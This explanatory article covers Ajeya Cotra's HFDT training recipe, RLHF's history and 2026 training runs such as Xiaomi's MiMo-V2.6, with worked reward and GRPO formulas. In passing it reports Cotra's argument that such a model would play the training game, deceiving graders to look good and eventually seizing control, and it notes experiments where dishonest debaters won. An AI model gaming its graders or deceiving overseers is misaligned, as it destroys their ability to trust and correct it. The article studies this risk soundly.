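# Advanced AI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on diverse tasks

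## What the idea is and what its terms mean

Human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT, is a hypothetical way to build very powerful AI almost entirely from existing methods. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, named the idea in July 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She defined it as training one powerful neural network to master a wide variety of challenging tasks at the same time, by reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. Her examples were software development, novel-writing, game play and forecasting.

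In a single training run, the same network would debug a program, estimate the probability of an election result, play Go and draft a chapter of a novel. After each attempt it would receive a score, and training would change the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whatever it learned from programming would be stored in the same network that writes the novel.

Cotra's larger purpose was to argue that if companies race ahead with this recipe and take only obvious precautions, AI systems will probably seize control from people. The recipe is a premise of that argument, and one can examine it separately.

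### The basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, the strengths of the connections between simple units. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Cotra's manager, Holden Karnofsky (2021), compared two chess programs to explain how this differs from ordinary software. Deep Blue's programmers wrote rules for judging a position, such as that capturing the opponent's queen is worth 9 points. AlphaZero started with random moves and played against itself. Each time White won, the training procedure slightly strengthened some connections and weakened others, so that the network associated positions like those in that game with a win for White. After a very large number of games, it could predict from the board which side was likely to win and choose its moves accordingly. No programmer wrote down how to make that judgement, and it is hard to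 work out from the numbers how the network makes it.

Language models go through a different first stage, pretraining. Engineers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust it, again by small changes, until it predicts well what comes next. Given "the capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". The result is a base model, which can contain a great deal of knowledge and still respond unhelpfully to requests. Fortune (2022) reported that when a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write similar phrases instead of an explanation. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on some random webpage. A webpage with one such request may well be a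 list of them, so the model may continue with more requests.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on attempts at a task instead of on predictions. A complete attempt is called an episode and consists of timesteps. At each timestep the model receives an observation and takes an action. It then receives a new observation, and sometimes the action earns a reward, which is a number. In chess, an episode is one game, each move is a timestep, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training pushes the model to increase the total reward over the rest of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37. The training procedure uses rewards to determine which behaviour to strengthen. The word "reward" can mislead, because the model need not want the number or even observe it.

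Human feedback supplies the reward for tasks that, unlike chess, have no rules to determine it. For example, a person reads two explanations of the Moon landing and picks the better one, and that choice becomes part of the training signal.

### From a backflip to a chatbot

The modern form of this technique grew out of the difficulty of telling a system what counts as doing a task well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to define one as a function of the robot's sensors. Having a person score every attempt was also impractical, because the systems of the day needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

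The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained a second network to stand in for the person. A human watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one. The second network, a reward model, learned to assign rewards that would account for such choices. If its rewards add up to a over the first clip and b over the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

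exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Two clips with equal total rewards have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip about a 73% chance. The researchers trained the reward model on the human's recorded choices while the agent trained on the reward model's scores, and they kept sending the human new clips throughout. When they instead gathered comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

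A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward for that behaviour. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert the agent trained on real human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Still, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of human labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. That made the method affordable, though each agent still learned only one task.

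Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 on a varied set of tasks. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and summaries. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences from these rankings. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, and reinforcement learning trained it to give answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had learned by imitation. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

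The resulting models, called InstructGPT, did what people asked far more often. The reply to the Moon-landing request now began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The skill of following instructions also seemed to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, yet the largest model could write a story in French on request, and it answered questions about program code more reliably than GPT-3 did. This evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts by hand and did not count successes. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages.

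Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that a procedure using so little computation and data has a limited ability to teach a model anything new, and that it mostly "unlocks" what the base model could already do. If that were true of reinforcement learning at every scale, HFDT would be a poor way to create new abilities. But it may have been true only of a small amount of training on easy tasks.

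### Cotra's proposal

Cotra proposed using existing training methods on a much larger scale and on much harder tasks. GPT-3 had already been trained to predict the next word, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had first been trained to imitate human players. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had been used to train models to follow instructions and to answer questions by searching the internet, and automated rewards had been used to train game-playing programs for even longer. On her account, the differences would be in the diversity and difficulty of the tasks, the scale and quality of the data, and the size and architecture of the model. A team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire a huge amount of human labour could potentially start right away. The project would be enormous, but the team would not need to learn anything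 fundamentally new on a technical level.

Cotra called the simplest version baseline HFDT. Its designers choose tasks and rewards that lead the model to behave in ways people judge desirable after inspecting its actions and their results. Nobody gives feedback on the computation inside the network. Cotra also left out advanced schemes in which AI systems help people supervise a model more capable than themselves because, she said, nobody had yet used them successfully to train a leading model.

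This training aims to produce what Cotra and Karnofsky call transformative AI. In 2016 Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything.

Karnofsky later described one kind of AI that would meet this standard, which he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It would automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He expected the effects to compound, because such systems could research how to make more and better systems of the same kind, which would then produce more ideas. He argued that today's AI does not start this loop because people still have to do part of the work and their number grows slowly.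 *Weak point in "most important century"* says the weakest point in his case is that AI might automate 99% of what research needs and still leave progress held back by the people doing the rest.

To show how trial and error could lead to PASTA, Karnofsky imagined an AI playing a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The AI can download papers, take notes, and design experiments and manufacturing processes. Human judges rate how quickly its work advances science, and training reinforces the actions that earn good ratings. Karnofsky thought this wildly impractical in this form. He thought it more likely that developers would train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers, checking them for errors, and managing other AIs, and that the combined system might develop over years without anyone having planned it.

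HFDT keeps the human ratings but replaces the one impossible game with many smaller tasks that people can set and score. Cotra also assumed that training would produce a single model, a general-purpose scientist that can do whatever a human researcher does at a computer. She named the model Alex and its maker Magma. She acknowledged that this was a simplification. She mainly expected slower progress and more division of labour between models, though she gave more than a 5% chance that some form of transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

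### Where the term stops

A network trained only to play chess falls outside HFDT because its training contains one task. Feedback used only to make a chatbot polite, such as ratings that stop it from insulting customers, doesn't count either. It changes how the model presents abilities it already has, whereas rewards in HFDT are also supposed to build abilities. InstructGPT falls somewhere between these two uses of feedback, since its tasks were varied but short, and few were hard. Cotra also treated large numbers of small specialised models that people chain together, and AI that programmers write by hand, as routes separate from HFDT.

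The term "human feedback" is broader than it sounds, because Cotra expected training to combine human judgments with automated scores, such as whether a program compiles or how much computation it uses. She compared this to a job in which an employee's standing depends on the boss's opinion, but the boss may base that opinion largely on sales figures. Similarly, the people who run the training may decide that the score is all they need for a certain game, but they can still overrule it. In one of Cotra's examples, the model has a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and winning by cheating gets a much lower reward than losing honestly.

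She also chose the name to dispute a common view. She wrote that many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards carry a high risk of producing AI with the wrong aims, but that most of them were optimistic about human feedback. Her definition excludes training that involves no human judgment. The boundary is not sharp, because a person has to write the automatic test, and it has become harder to draw as developers have come to rely on checkable answers and on AI models as graders.

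Cotra assumed that HFDT "scales far", meaning that larger models and harder tasks would eventually yield AI able to advance science on its own. She found this plausible but did not defend it. She noted that the network might have to be too large for anyone to afford soon, that developers might fail to produce tasks that are hard and varied enough, or that the optimisation might run into problems. It is therefore still an open question whether this kind of training would produce advanced AI and, if it did, what that AI could do and would try to do.

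## The hypothetical model and how it would be trained

Alex, Cotra's hypothetical model, is meant to work in fields such as chip design, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics and machine learning. Its maker, Magma, trains it for remote research work. It should learn to look things up, answer email, join calls with collaborators, write code, run design and mathematics software, and train other AI models.

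### Alex at the computer

Alex takes in an image of a computer screen, outputs a single keystroke, mouse movement or click, and then takes in the next image. If it is fixing a bug, one image might show a line of code with the cursor at the end, and the next might show the same line with one character deleted. The same input and output formats would work for email, chess and chip design, so Magma's engineers would not have to build a new interface for each task. Cotra chose this setup because it is easy to picture. She expected a real system to use formats better suited to machines.

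Memory is a harder problem because an episode might cover a whole research project, in which Alex investigates an odd result, proposes explanations, runs experiments and writes the paper. At one keystroke per timestep, that could take many millions of timesteps, more than the networks of 2022 could keep track of. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a technical supplement to her post, Cotra sketched a way around this. At each timestep the network receives the screen image, its own internal state from the previous step, and any records it has retrieved from a database. It outputs an action, instructions to store or fetch records, and predictions of the next screen image and the size of the final reward. Predicting the screen should teach the network how the computer responds to its actions, and predicting the reward should help it connect early decisions with much later results. The database is empty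 at the start of every episode, so Alex begins with its trained skills but no record of earlier attempts. It can also write notes to itself in a document, and training will reinforce that habit if it leads to higher rewards.

Cotra thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build exactly this, and some developers have since lengthened memory in another way. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the transformer, the usual design for language models, which refers directly to earlier text. Its engineers reduced the computation this takes, so the model can process a million tokens at once. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At roughly four characters per token, a million tokens correspond to about four million keystrokes, though that total covers both what the model reads and what it writes. This approaches the episode length Cotra had in mind.

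### Prediction, imitation and reinforcement

Magma's engineers first train Alex to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video. This pretraining is like GPT-3's, but uses a wider range of data.

Next, Alex learns to imitate people using computers. Given a sequence of screen images, it should produce the action that a person took at that point. Cotra suggested that the examples might come from screen captures and keystroke logs on the laptops of Magma's employees. This stage only has to get Alex to do roughly the sorts of things a person would do, instead of pressing keys at random. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model has tried, and random typing would practically never produce a working program.

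In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would collect almost exactly this kind of data. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, new software would record clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional snapshots of the screen to train AI agents. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, which included private conversations. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta has not said whether it ever used the data for training. The episode is therefore evidence that a large developer wanted such data, but not that training on it works. In its announcement to staff, Meta also described AI models as excellent at research and coding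 but weak at choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. This suggests that models had become good at technical work largely without learning to operate a screen as Alex does.

After imitation comes reinforcement learning, with rewards from people, a game engine or other models. Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode. With n steps left, that sum is

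G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that Alex has three steps in which to write a program. If it plans first, it earns nothing for the plan, 2 for a clean draft, and 10 when the finished program passes every test. If it starts typing at once, it earns 3 for a quick draft, nothing for the next step, and 4 for a program that passes some of the tests. With γ = 0.9, the two sums are

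planning first: 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9

typing at once: 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.24

Training would therefore favour planning. With γ = 0.5, the sums are 3.5 and 4, so training would favour the hasty approach. The designers' choice of γ affects how far ahead training would encourage the model to look. In an episode of a million steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the final reward to almost nothing, while 0.999999 would preserve about 37% of it.

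The sum also ends when the episode ends. If the program fails a month later, the failure doesn't affect training unless Magma's engineers wait that long and include it in the reward.

### Sample tasks and their rewards

In Cotra's scenario, Magma's engineers arrange the tasks in a curriculum. They choose the tasks so that Alex's skills will carry over to the unfamiliar problems scientists and engineers meet in their daily work.

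| Task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Hard mathematics puzzles, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad | How close the answer is to correct, as people judge it, and how quickly Alex produces it |
| Chess, StarCraft, Go, poker and other games | The score or the probability of winning, and whether the play looks sensible to human experts |
| Writing software | How efficiently the code runs, whether a compiler or a human reviewer finds bugs, and what people think of its style |
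| Answering questions on many subjects | Whether people believe the answer is true and helpful, with a negative reward if they believe it is false, overconfident or unhelpful |
| Advice on business decisions and new products | How promising the ideas sound to people and how well things go when someone acts on them, with a negative reward for illegal or immoral plans |

Cotra mentioned that "quickly" could refer to time, computation, the amount of human help or the number of lines in a proof. Each measure would encourage a different habit. For instance, penalizing Alex for using human help would teach it to work alone, which is useful in a scientist but less desirable when it should ask for help.

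Most of these rewards combine a measurement with someone's opinion, in proportions that vary a good deal. The reward for an answer about economics depends on what the evaluator believes, so an evaluator with a mistaken belief will reward answers that share it. Cotra later starts from cases like this to argue that Alex would play the training game, meaning that it would knowingly act to look good to its graders.

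Business advice is perhaps the hardest task on the list to evaluate. An evaluator can say within minutes whether a product sounds promising, but its sales may not be clear for a year, and even then they may be due to luck or a competitor. Yet Cotra expected real-world results like these to matter more once Alex was at work. Magma could then base rewards on how efficiently Alex's chip designs compute, whether experiments confirm its hypotheses, or how much money it earns for the company in a day.

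### What Cotra assumed

Cotra's argument about AI takeover rests on three assumptions, two of which concern how companies behave. Under the "racing forward" assumption, Magma tries to train the most powerful model it can, rather than one that only imitates people or excels in one narrow field. It does not pause before its models become capable of defeating all of humanity.

Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only basic precautions against a takeover. If its researchers notice that Alex answers certain questions deceptively, they write more questions that invite deception, give deceptive answers a negative reward, and train Alex again. They then test it on similar questions held out of training. Cotra expected this procedure to remove the faults that people can understand and test for, such as prejudiced remarks or the accidental deletion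 of a company's code. She adopted both assumptions to explore what would happen without further precautions, not because she thought they were true, but she was less hopeful than many safety researchers that companies would slow down when their models became dangerous.

The remaining assumption is that HFDT scales far enough to produce a model like Alex with no change to the basic method. Cotra did not defend this assumption, but she pointed out that a growing number of executives and researchers at AI companies believed something of the kind could work soon. Their opinion is some evidence, since they know the systems well, but it is not an argument. Because Cotra assumes that Alex's training succeeds, its success cannot be evidence that the method works. Even her argument that Alex would be broadly competent and a creative planner starts from the premise that Alex is powerful enough to transform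 science.

Cotra thought one way the assumption could fail was that the necessary network would cost too much. Elsewhere in the post, she estimated that the human brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes, one for each connection between neurons. Storing that much would take around 1,000 of the leading AI chips of early 2021. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is 1.6% of the estimated number of connections in the brain. The comparison doesn't settle much, because nobody knows how many parameters an artificial scientist needs or whether one parameter is equivalent to one connection.

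A shortage of suitable tasks could also make it fail. There are many Olympiad problems with known solutions, but a task that resembles six months of materials research is much harder to write, and someone has to be able to grade the result.

Finally, optimisation could fail to produce a capable model even if the network is large enough and the tasks exist. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) contains a small example. The developers of a language model for company use tried reinforcement learning on several kinds of task in the same run. The model got worse at following instructions, because optimising for the other rewards made it less careful about strict constraints. These were preliminary experiments by one team, which avoided the problem by training separate models and then blending their parameters. But the result is directly relevant to HFDT, which Cotra defined as mastering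 many tasks at the same time.

### What the baseline leaves out

Cotra excluded feedback on a model's internal computation from the baseline because nobody had yet used it successfully to train a leading model. Researchers might, for example, learn to read what the network is computing while it answers a question, and reward or penalise that directly. They might also penalise some feature of the process, such as long thinking time, on the theory that a lie takes longer to prepare than the truth.

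Cotra left out debate, an advanced method for helping human supervision keep pace with AI, for the same reason. In a debate, AI systems argue over a claim that is too large for a person to judge, dividing it into smaller and smaller claims until they reach ones that anybody can check, such as whether ice floats in water. When Cotra wrote, nobody had shown that this works for a question like "Is this action harmless?" According to Cold Takes, the only systematic experiment on debate that she knew of had used people in place of models and found that a dishonest debater often had a way to win. Even a working method might need more computation or data than the baseline, which would tempt companies to cut corners.

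The boundary of baseline HFDT is fuzzy. Cotra expected the baseline to include simple help from AI, such as a person asking one AI system a question while grading another. She excluded only methods so reliable that a model in training could not find ways to deceive its supervisors. The boundary also depends on the date. If a company successfully trained its leading model with debate, debate would pass Cotra's test and become part of the baseline.

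### Alex compared with the models of 2026

Cotra simplified her story in several ways. Magma trains Alex in one giant run, starting from an untrained network. During this lab phase, Alex stays on Magma's servers and works with downloaded copies of parts of the internet. Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies, which begin to affect the outside world and keep learning from their work there. Alex is a general scientist when it is released, and copies specialise only afterwards. The story, which Cotra often imagined taking place in the late 2020s, also begins in a world where AI has not yet done much to speed up research.

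She called the scenario very unlikely in this exact form. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and companies training large models continuously for many years, with no clear line between deploying one model and training the next. By the time AI transformed the world, the leading systems would have inherited years of experience from earlier deployed systems, and most of their further training would be "learning from doing". She used the simpler story because it is easier to explain, and because the sooner transformative AI arrives, the more likely it is to arrive in roughly that way.

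Development in 2026 matches neither picture completely. Companies do build on earlier training runs, as Cotra expected. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports in *Composer 2.5* that it built the coding model of that name and its predecessor on the same network, Kimi K2.5. Another developer, Moonshot, had trained and released that network.

Specialisation has taken a form between Alex and Cotra's forecast. After pretraining, DeepSeek's engineers trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent work (in which a model acts through software tools over many steps). Each expert learned from examples in its area, then from reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that area. The engineers then trained a single model to combine the experts' abilities.

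*MOPD* (2026) describes this last step. The single model answers a question, and the expert in that subject, such as mathematics or coding, scores each token of the answer by how likely the expert would have been to write it. The single model gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might give it one reward at the end. It also practises on its own answers, because a model that only copies an expert's answers can go wrong once it has written something the expert never would have.

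*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that the developers of several other recent frontier models have adopted this method. One reason for separate training is that mathematics, coding and instruction following need different data, rewards and training settings. Developers therefore divide the work among models during training, which is closer to Cotra's forecast than to her story, but the result is one general model, like Alex.

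Cursor has gone furthest towards learning on the job. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns its customers' reactions into rewards. Its engineers collect billions of tokens from customers' use of the current model, estimate from users' responses which behaviour helped, adjust the network and check that the new version is not worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. In Cursor's own comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These small gains come on top of training in simulated coding environments, which is still the main way to train such models. Jackson and colleagues wanted to train on real users as well because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

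Cursor's method has so far depended on short tasks, where a user usually reacts within an hour of a suggested edit. The team expects future agents to work alone for hours, which would make feedback rarer but also clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. The wait for feedback would be even longer on projects as long as the ones Cotra imagined for Alex.

Elsewhere, training and deployment are more separate than Cotra expected. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, says that systems trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once they are in use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly says that developers release a fixed language model and do not use the experience it accumulates in deployment to improve it. Both papers propose to change this, which is some reason to emphasise the problem. But the obstacles to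 learning from deployment are easy to understand. The company that trains a model often cannot see the computers and documents its customers use it on, and customers rarely give a numerical score. Cursor can observe whether a programmer keeps a line of code, but a company whose model drafts a legal argument may never learn whether the argument persuaded the judge.

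## How a training run of this kind works in 2026

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run that fits Cotra's definition more closely than DeepSeek's, because Xiaomi trained one model on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity at the same time. The company published figures for each stage, from pretraining to the final scores.

Its engineers trained two models in much the same way, MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 1.02 trillion parameters and MiMo-V2.6-Flash with 310 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which nearly every layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks and a component called the router selects eight of them to process each token. Pro therefore uses only about 42 billion parameters per token and Flash about 15 billion, so a long run takes much less computation than the full sizes suggest.

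### Before reinforcement learning

Pretraining for both models began with text alone (web pages, books, academic papers and program code), and the engineers then added images, video and audio. Pro trained on 30 trillion tokens, including 3 trillion in the mixed stage. Flash, though smaller, trained on 48 trillion, including 22 trillion in the mixed stage. Some of the images showed software interfaces, which exposed the models to screens before they had to operate one.

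The next stage was mid-training, which continues training on existing data but changes the mixture. The new mixture centred on agent trajectories, which are records of an agent working through a task, for example by opening a file, running a command, reading the error message and trying something else. The engineers mixed these records with high-quality text, whole code repositories, images, video and audio. Towards the end, they raised the amount of material the model can handle at once from 256,000 tokens to a million.

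Agent trajectories serve the same purpose as the recordings of employees in Alex's training. A model trained on many debugging sessions will at least run the tests when given a bug, and some of its attempts to fix the bug will succeed. Xiaomi calls this expanding the "exploration space" for the next stage.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. In early experiments on mixed tasks, the optimiser from pretraining used data less efficiently as the batches grew. The engineers therefore switched most of the network to a different optimiser during mid-training, to prepare it for the very large batches planned for reinforcement learning.

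A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed, in which the model imitated worked examples, as GPT-3 did when it was trained to become InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning began after that.

### How the update works

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The model makes 16 attempts from the same starting point. They differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random, and an early difference can lead to a different repair. Tests then check each result. Four attempts pass and receive a reward of 1, and the other twelve receive 0.

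The training procedure compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In the standard version of the method, whose name is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the score that matters is the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 rewards in the group. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. So

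a pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

a fail gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The numbers sum to zero, since four passes at +1.73 total about 6.9 and twelve fails at −0.58 total about −6.9.

Each reward is compared with the reward expected on that task because a reward of 1 is unremarkable on an easy task but a sign of unusually good performance on a hard one. Cotra's sketch of Alex included a learned prediction of the reward, whereas GRPO estimates the expected reward from the other attempts at the same task.

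If all 16 attempts pass, the mean is 1 and every attempt scores exactly that, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the model's update. The same happens if all 16 fail. In both cases the standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and the software has to treat the result as zero or drop the group. Xiaomi filters out such groups and fills the batch with others.

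If the model solves a task once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success only about 15% of the time. If it never solves the task, it learns nothing from practice alone. As the model improves, tasks that used to be useful become too easy. Some of Xiaomi's coding tasks stay useful even when every solution passes, because a grader also scores the solutions' quality, which can still differ.

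### Xiaomi's version of the objective

The quantity that Xiaomi's engineers minimised is

L = −E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ Mᵢₜ Aᵢ log π(oᵢₜ) ]

In this formula, i runs over the attempts in a group and t over the tokens in an attempt. N is the total number of tokens in the group, and π(oᵢₜ) is the probability the current model gives token t of attempt i. E is the average over tasks. Lowering L means raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one, as in the bug example.

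The first difference from the standard version is in Aᵢ. Xiaomi subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a pass in the example gets +0.75 and a fail gets −0.25. Within a single group this changes only the size of the push. Across groups it changes which tasks count for more:

| Passes out of 16 | With division (pass / fail) | Without division (pass / fail) |
|---|---|---|
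| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +0.94 / −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.06 / −0.94 |

With division, the only success on a hard task counts almost four times as much as a success on a task where half the attempts succeed, compared with a little less than twice as much without division. Xiaomi's version, which skips the division, therefore relies less on isolated results. That is sensible if a lone success is often a lucky guess or the product of a faulty test, but the model also learns relatively less from a rare real success on a hard problem.

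The factor ρ corrects for attempts that are out of date. Long attempts take so much time that the engineers don't wait for all of them to finish before updating the model. They interrupt the unfinished ones and let the new version continue from the same point. By the time an attempt enters a batch, the current model may assign different probabilities to its tokens than the version that wrote them did. For each token, ρ is the current probability divided by the old one, so if the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, ρ is 1.5. M is 1 when ρ is within a permitted range, initially 0.2 to 5, and 0 otherwise, which excludes the token from the update. When the model's choices became too predictable during the run, the engineers loosened the limits for successful attempts and tightened them for failed ones to keep it trying different things.

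Dividing by N makes each task count equally, however long its attempts are. Otherwise, a task that takes a hundred thousand tokens would count far more than a short one. Xiaomi reports that this choice also kept the model's answers from getting longer too quickly.

This method still assigns credit crudely, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt passes after spending an hour on an approach that failed, the tokens from that hour get credit too. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the useful steps from the useless ones. To help with this, Xiaomi's engineers added rules for a few errors that software can detect, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. The tokens of such an error got no credit when the attempt passed and an extra penalty when it failed. The engineers also reduced the reward for passing attempts that were much longer than the others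 in their group, but only on tasks where enough attempts had passed. On hard tasks, attempts could still run up to the context limit without this penalty.

Cotra left the choice of discount factor to Magma's engineers. In a run of this kind the factor is effectively 1, because the only outcome comes at the end and the first token gets as much credit for it as the last.

### Many tasks in one batch

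In each training step, Xiaomi's system collects 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 in total, and then updates the model. A step contains between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens, or 110,000 to 150,000 per attempt, which is about the length of a novel. Coding makes up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12% and cybersecurity 4%. The remaining 3% train the model to follow its context.

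Xiaomi's timeline of the two runs covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 attempts and roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens per model. That is about 0.3% of the number of tokens used to pretrain Pro. The percentage understates the work involved, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and a grader has to assess the results. Still, a modern run of this kind supplies only a small share of a model's training material, even at a size Xiaomi called a leap in scale.

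Mixing tasks complicates batching because some tasks take much longer than others. The engineers measured 25 sources of tasks and found that attempts from the slowest took 66 times as long as those from the fastest. If each batch took whatever finished first, it would fill up with short tasks, and the model would get little practice at long ones. To keep the intended mixture, their scheduling software keeps more attempts running on the slow sources and accounts for how many groups from each source the filter will reject.

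The router caused a different problem. In a trial run with Pro, the engineers let reinforcement learning change the router along with the rest of the network. After 20 steps, the share of sub-networks in one layer that received hardly any tokens had risen from 0.5% to 22%, while the busiest one handled 16 times the average load. When the engineers restored the router's original parameters, the balance returned and the benchmark scores stayed the same. They froze the router for the main run. Cotra had allowed for the possibility that optimisation would run into problems at scale, and this was one, though it had a simple fix. Most of the other interruptions were ordinary: faulty memory in the chips, a grader that lost its connection, and batches too large for a computer's memory.

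### Cost and results

Xiaomi says reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Of the money spent on Pro, 43.8% went to generating attempts, 43.5% to updating the model and 12.7% to grading. If the 30 steps are the whole run, each of Pro's attempts cost about $3.50, including its share of the grading and updating. The breakdown doesn't include pretraining, building the tasks or earlier experiments, so a company starting from nothing would spend far more.

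Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Each figure averages three attempts per task. Scores also rose on tests of office automation and visual coding. The models used more tokens as they improved, so part of the gain may come from working longer on each problem.

The improvement did not depend on a particular harness, the software that passes an agent instructions, runs its commands and returns the output. In an experiment with several simple harnesses, Xiaomi's engineers also tested the model in three that they had kept out of training, and its average score on DeepSWE in those three rose from about 50% to 66%. This is a modest kind of transfer, since the tasks were still programming tasks, but it shows that the model had learned more than the quirks of its training software.

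Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement over the previous generation. The finished MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 on the same benchmark, while its successor scored 58.4 before reinforcement learning began. Most of the gain therefore came from the earlier stages, which included the new mid-training on agent trajectories. The engineers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each stage contributed.

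After the run, Xiaomi's engineers added a final stage of distillation, in which specialist teacher models corrected the model token by token, a method DeepSeek also used. They did this partly to cover work for which they could not design reliable rewards, such as long game-development projects and scientific research. The teachers for these open-ended tasks had learned by imitating synthetic demonstrations. So the model was trained by imitation for scientific research, the work Cotra had most in mind for Alex, and by reinforcement learning mainly for tasks that software could check or another model could grade.

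The finished version of Pro scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 82.0, slightly below both, on a test of using ordinary desktop and web programs, the test most similar to Alex's work at its computer. It was much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning software flaws into working attacks, scoring 47.9 on ExploitBench against 78.5.

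Xiaomi reported all these figures itself, and several of the benchmarks are private to the company. It has published the training log and software, a small model and about 7,000 tasks, so outsiders can repeat a smaller version of the run. Nobody can tell from the results whether mixing the tasks helped, because that would take a comparison with specialist models trained on the same budget.

### A run that left more to reinforcement learning

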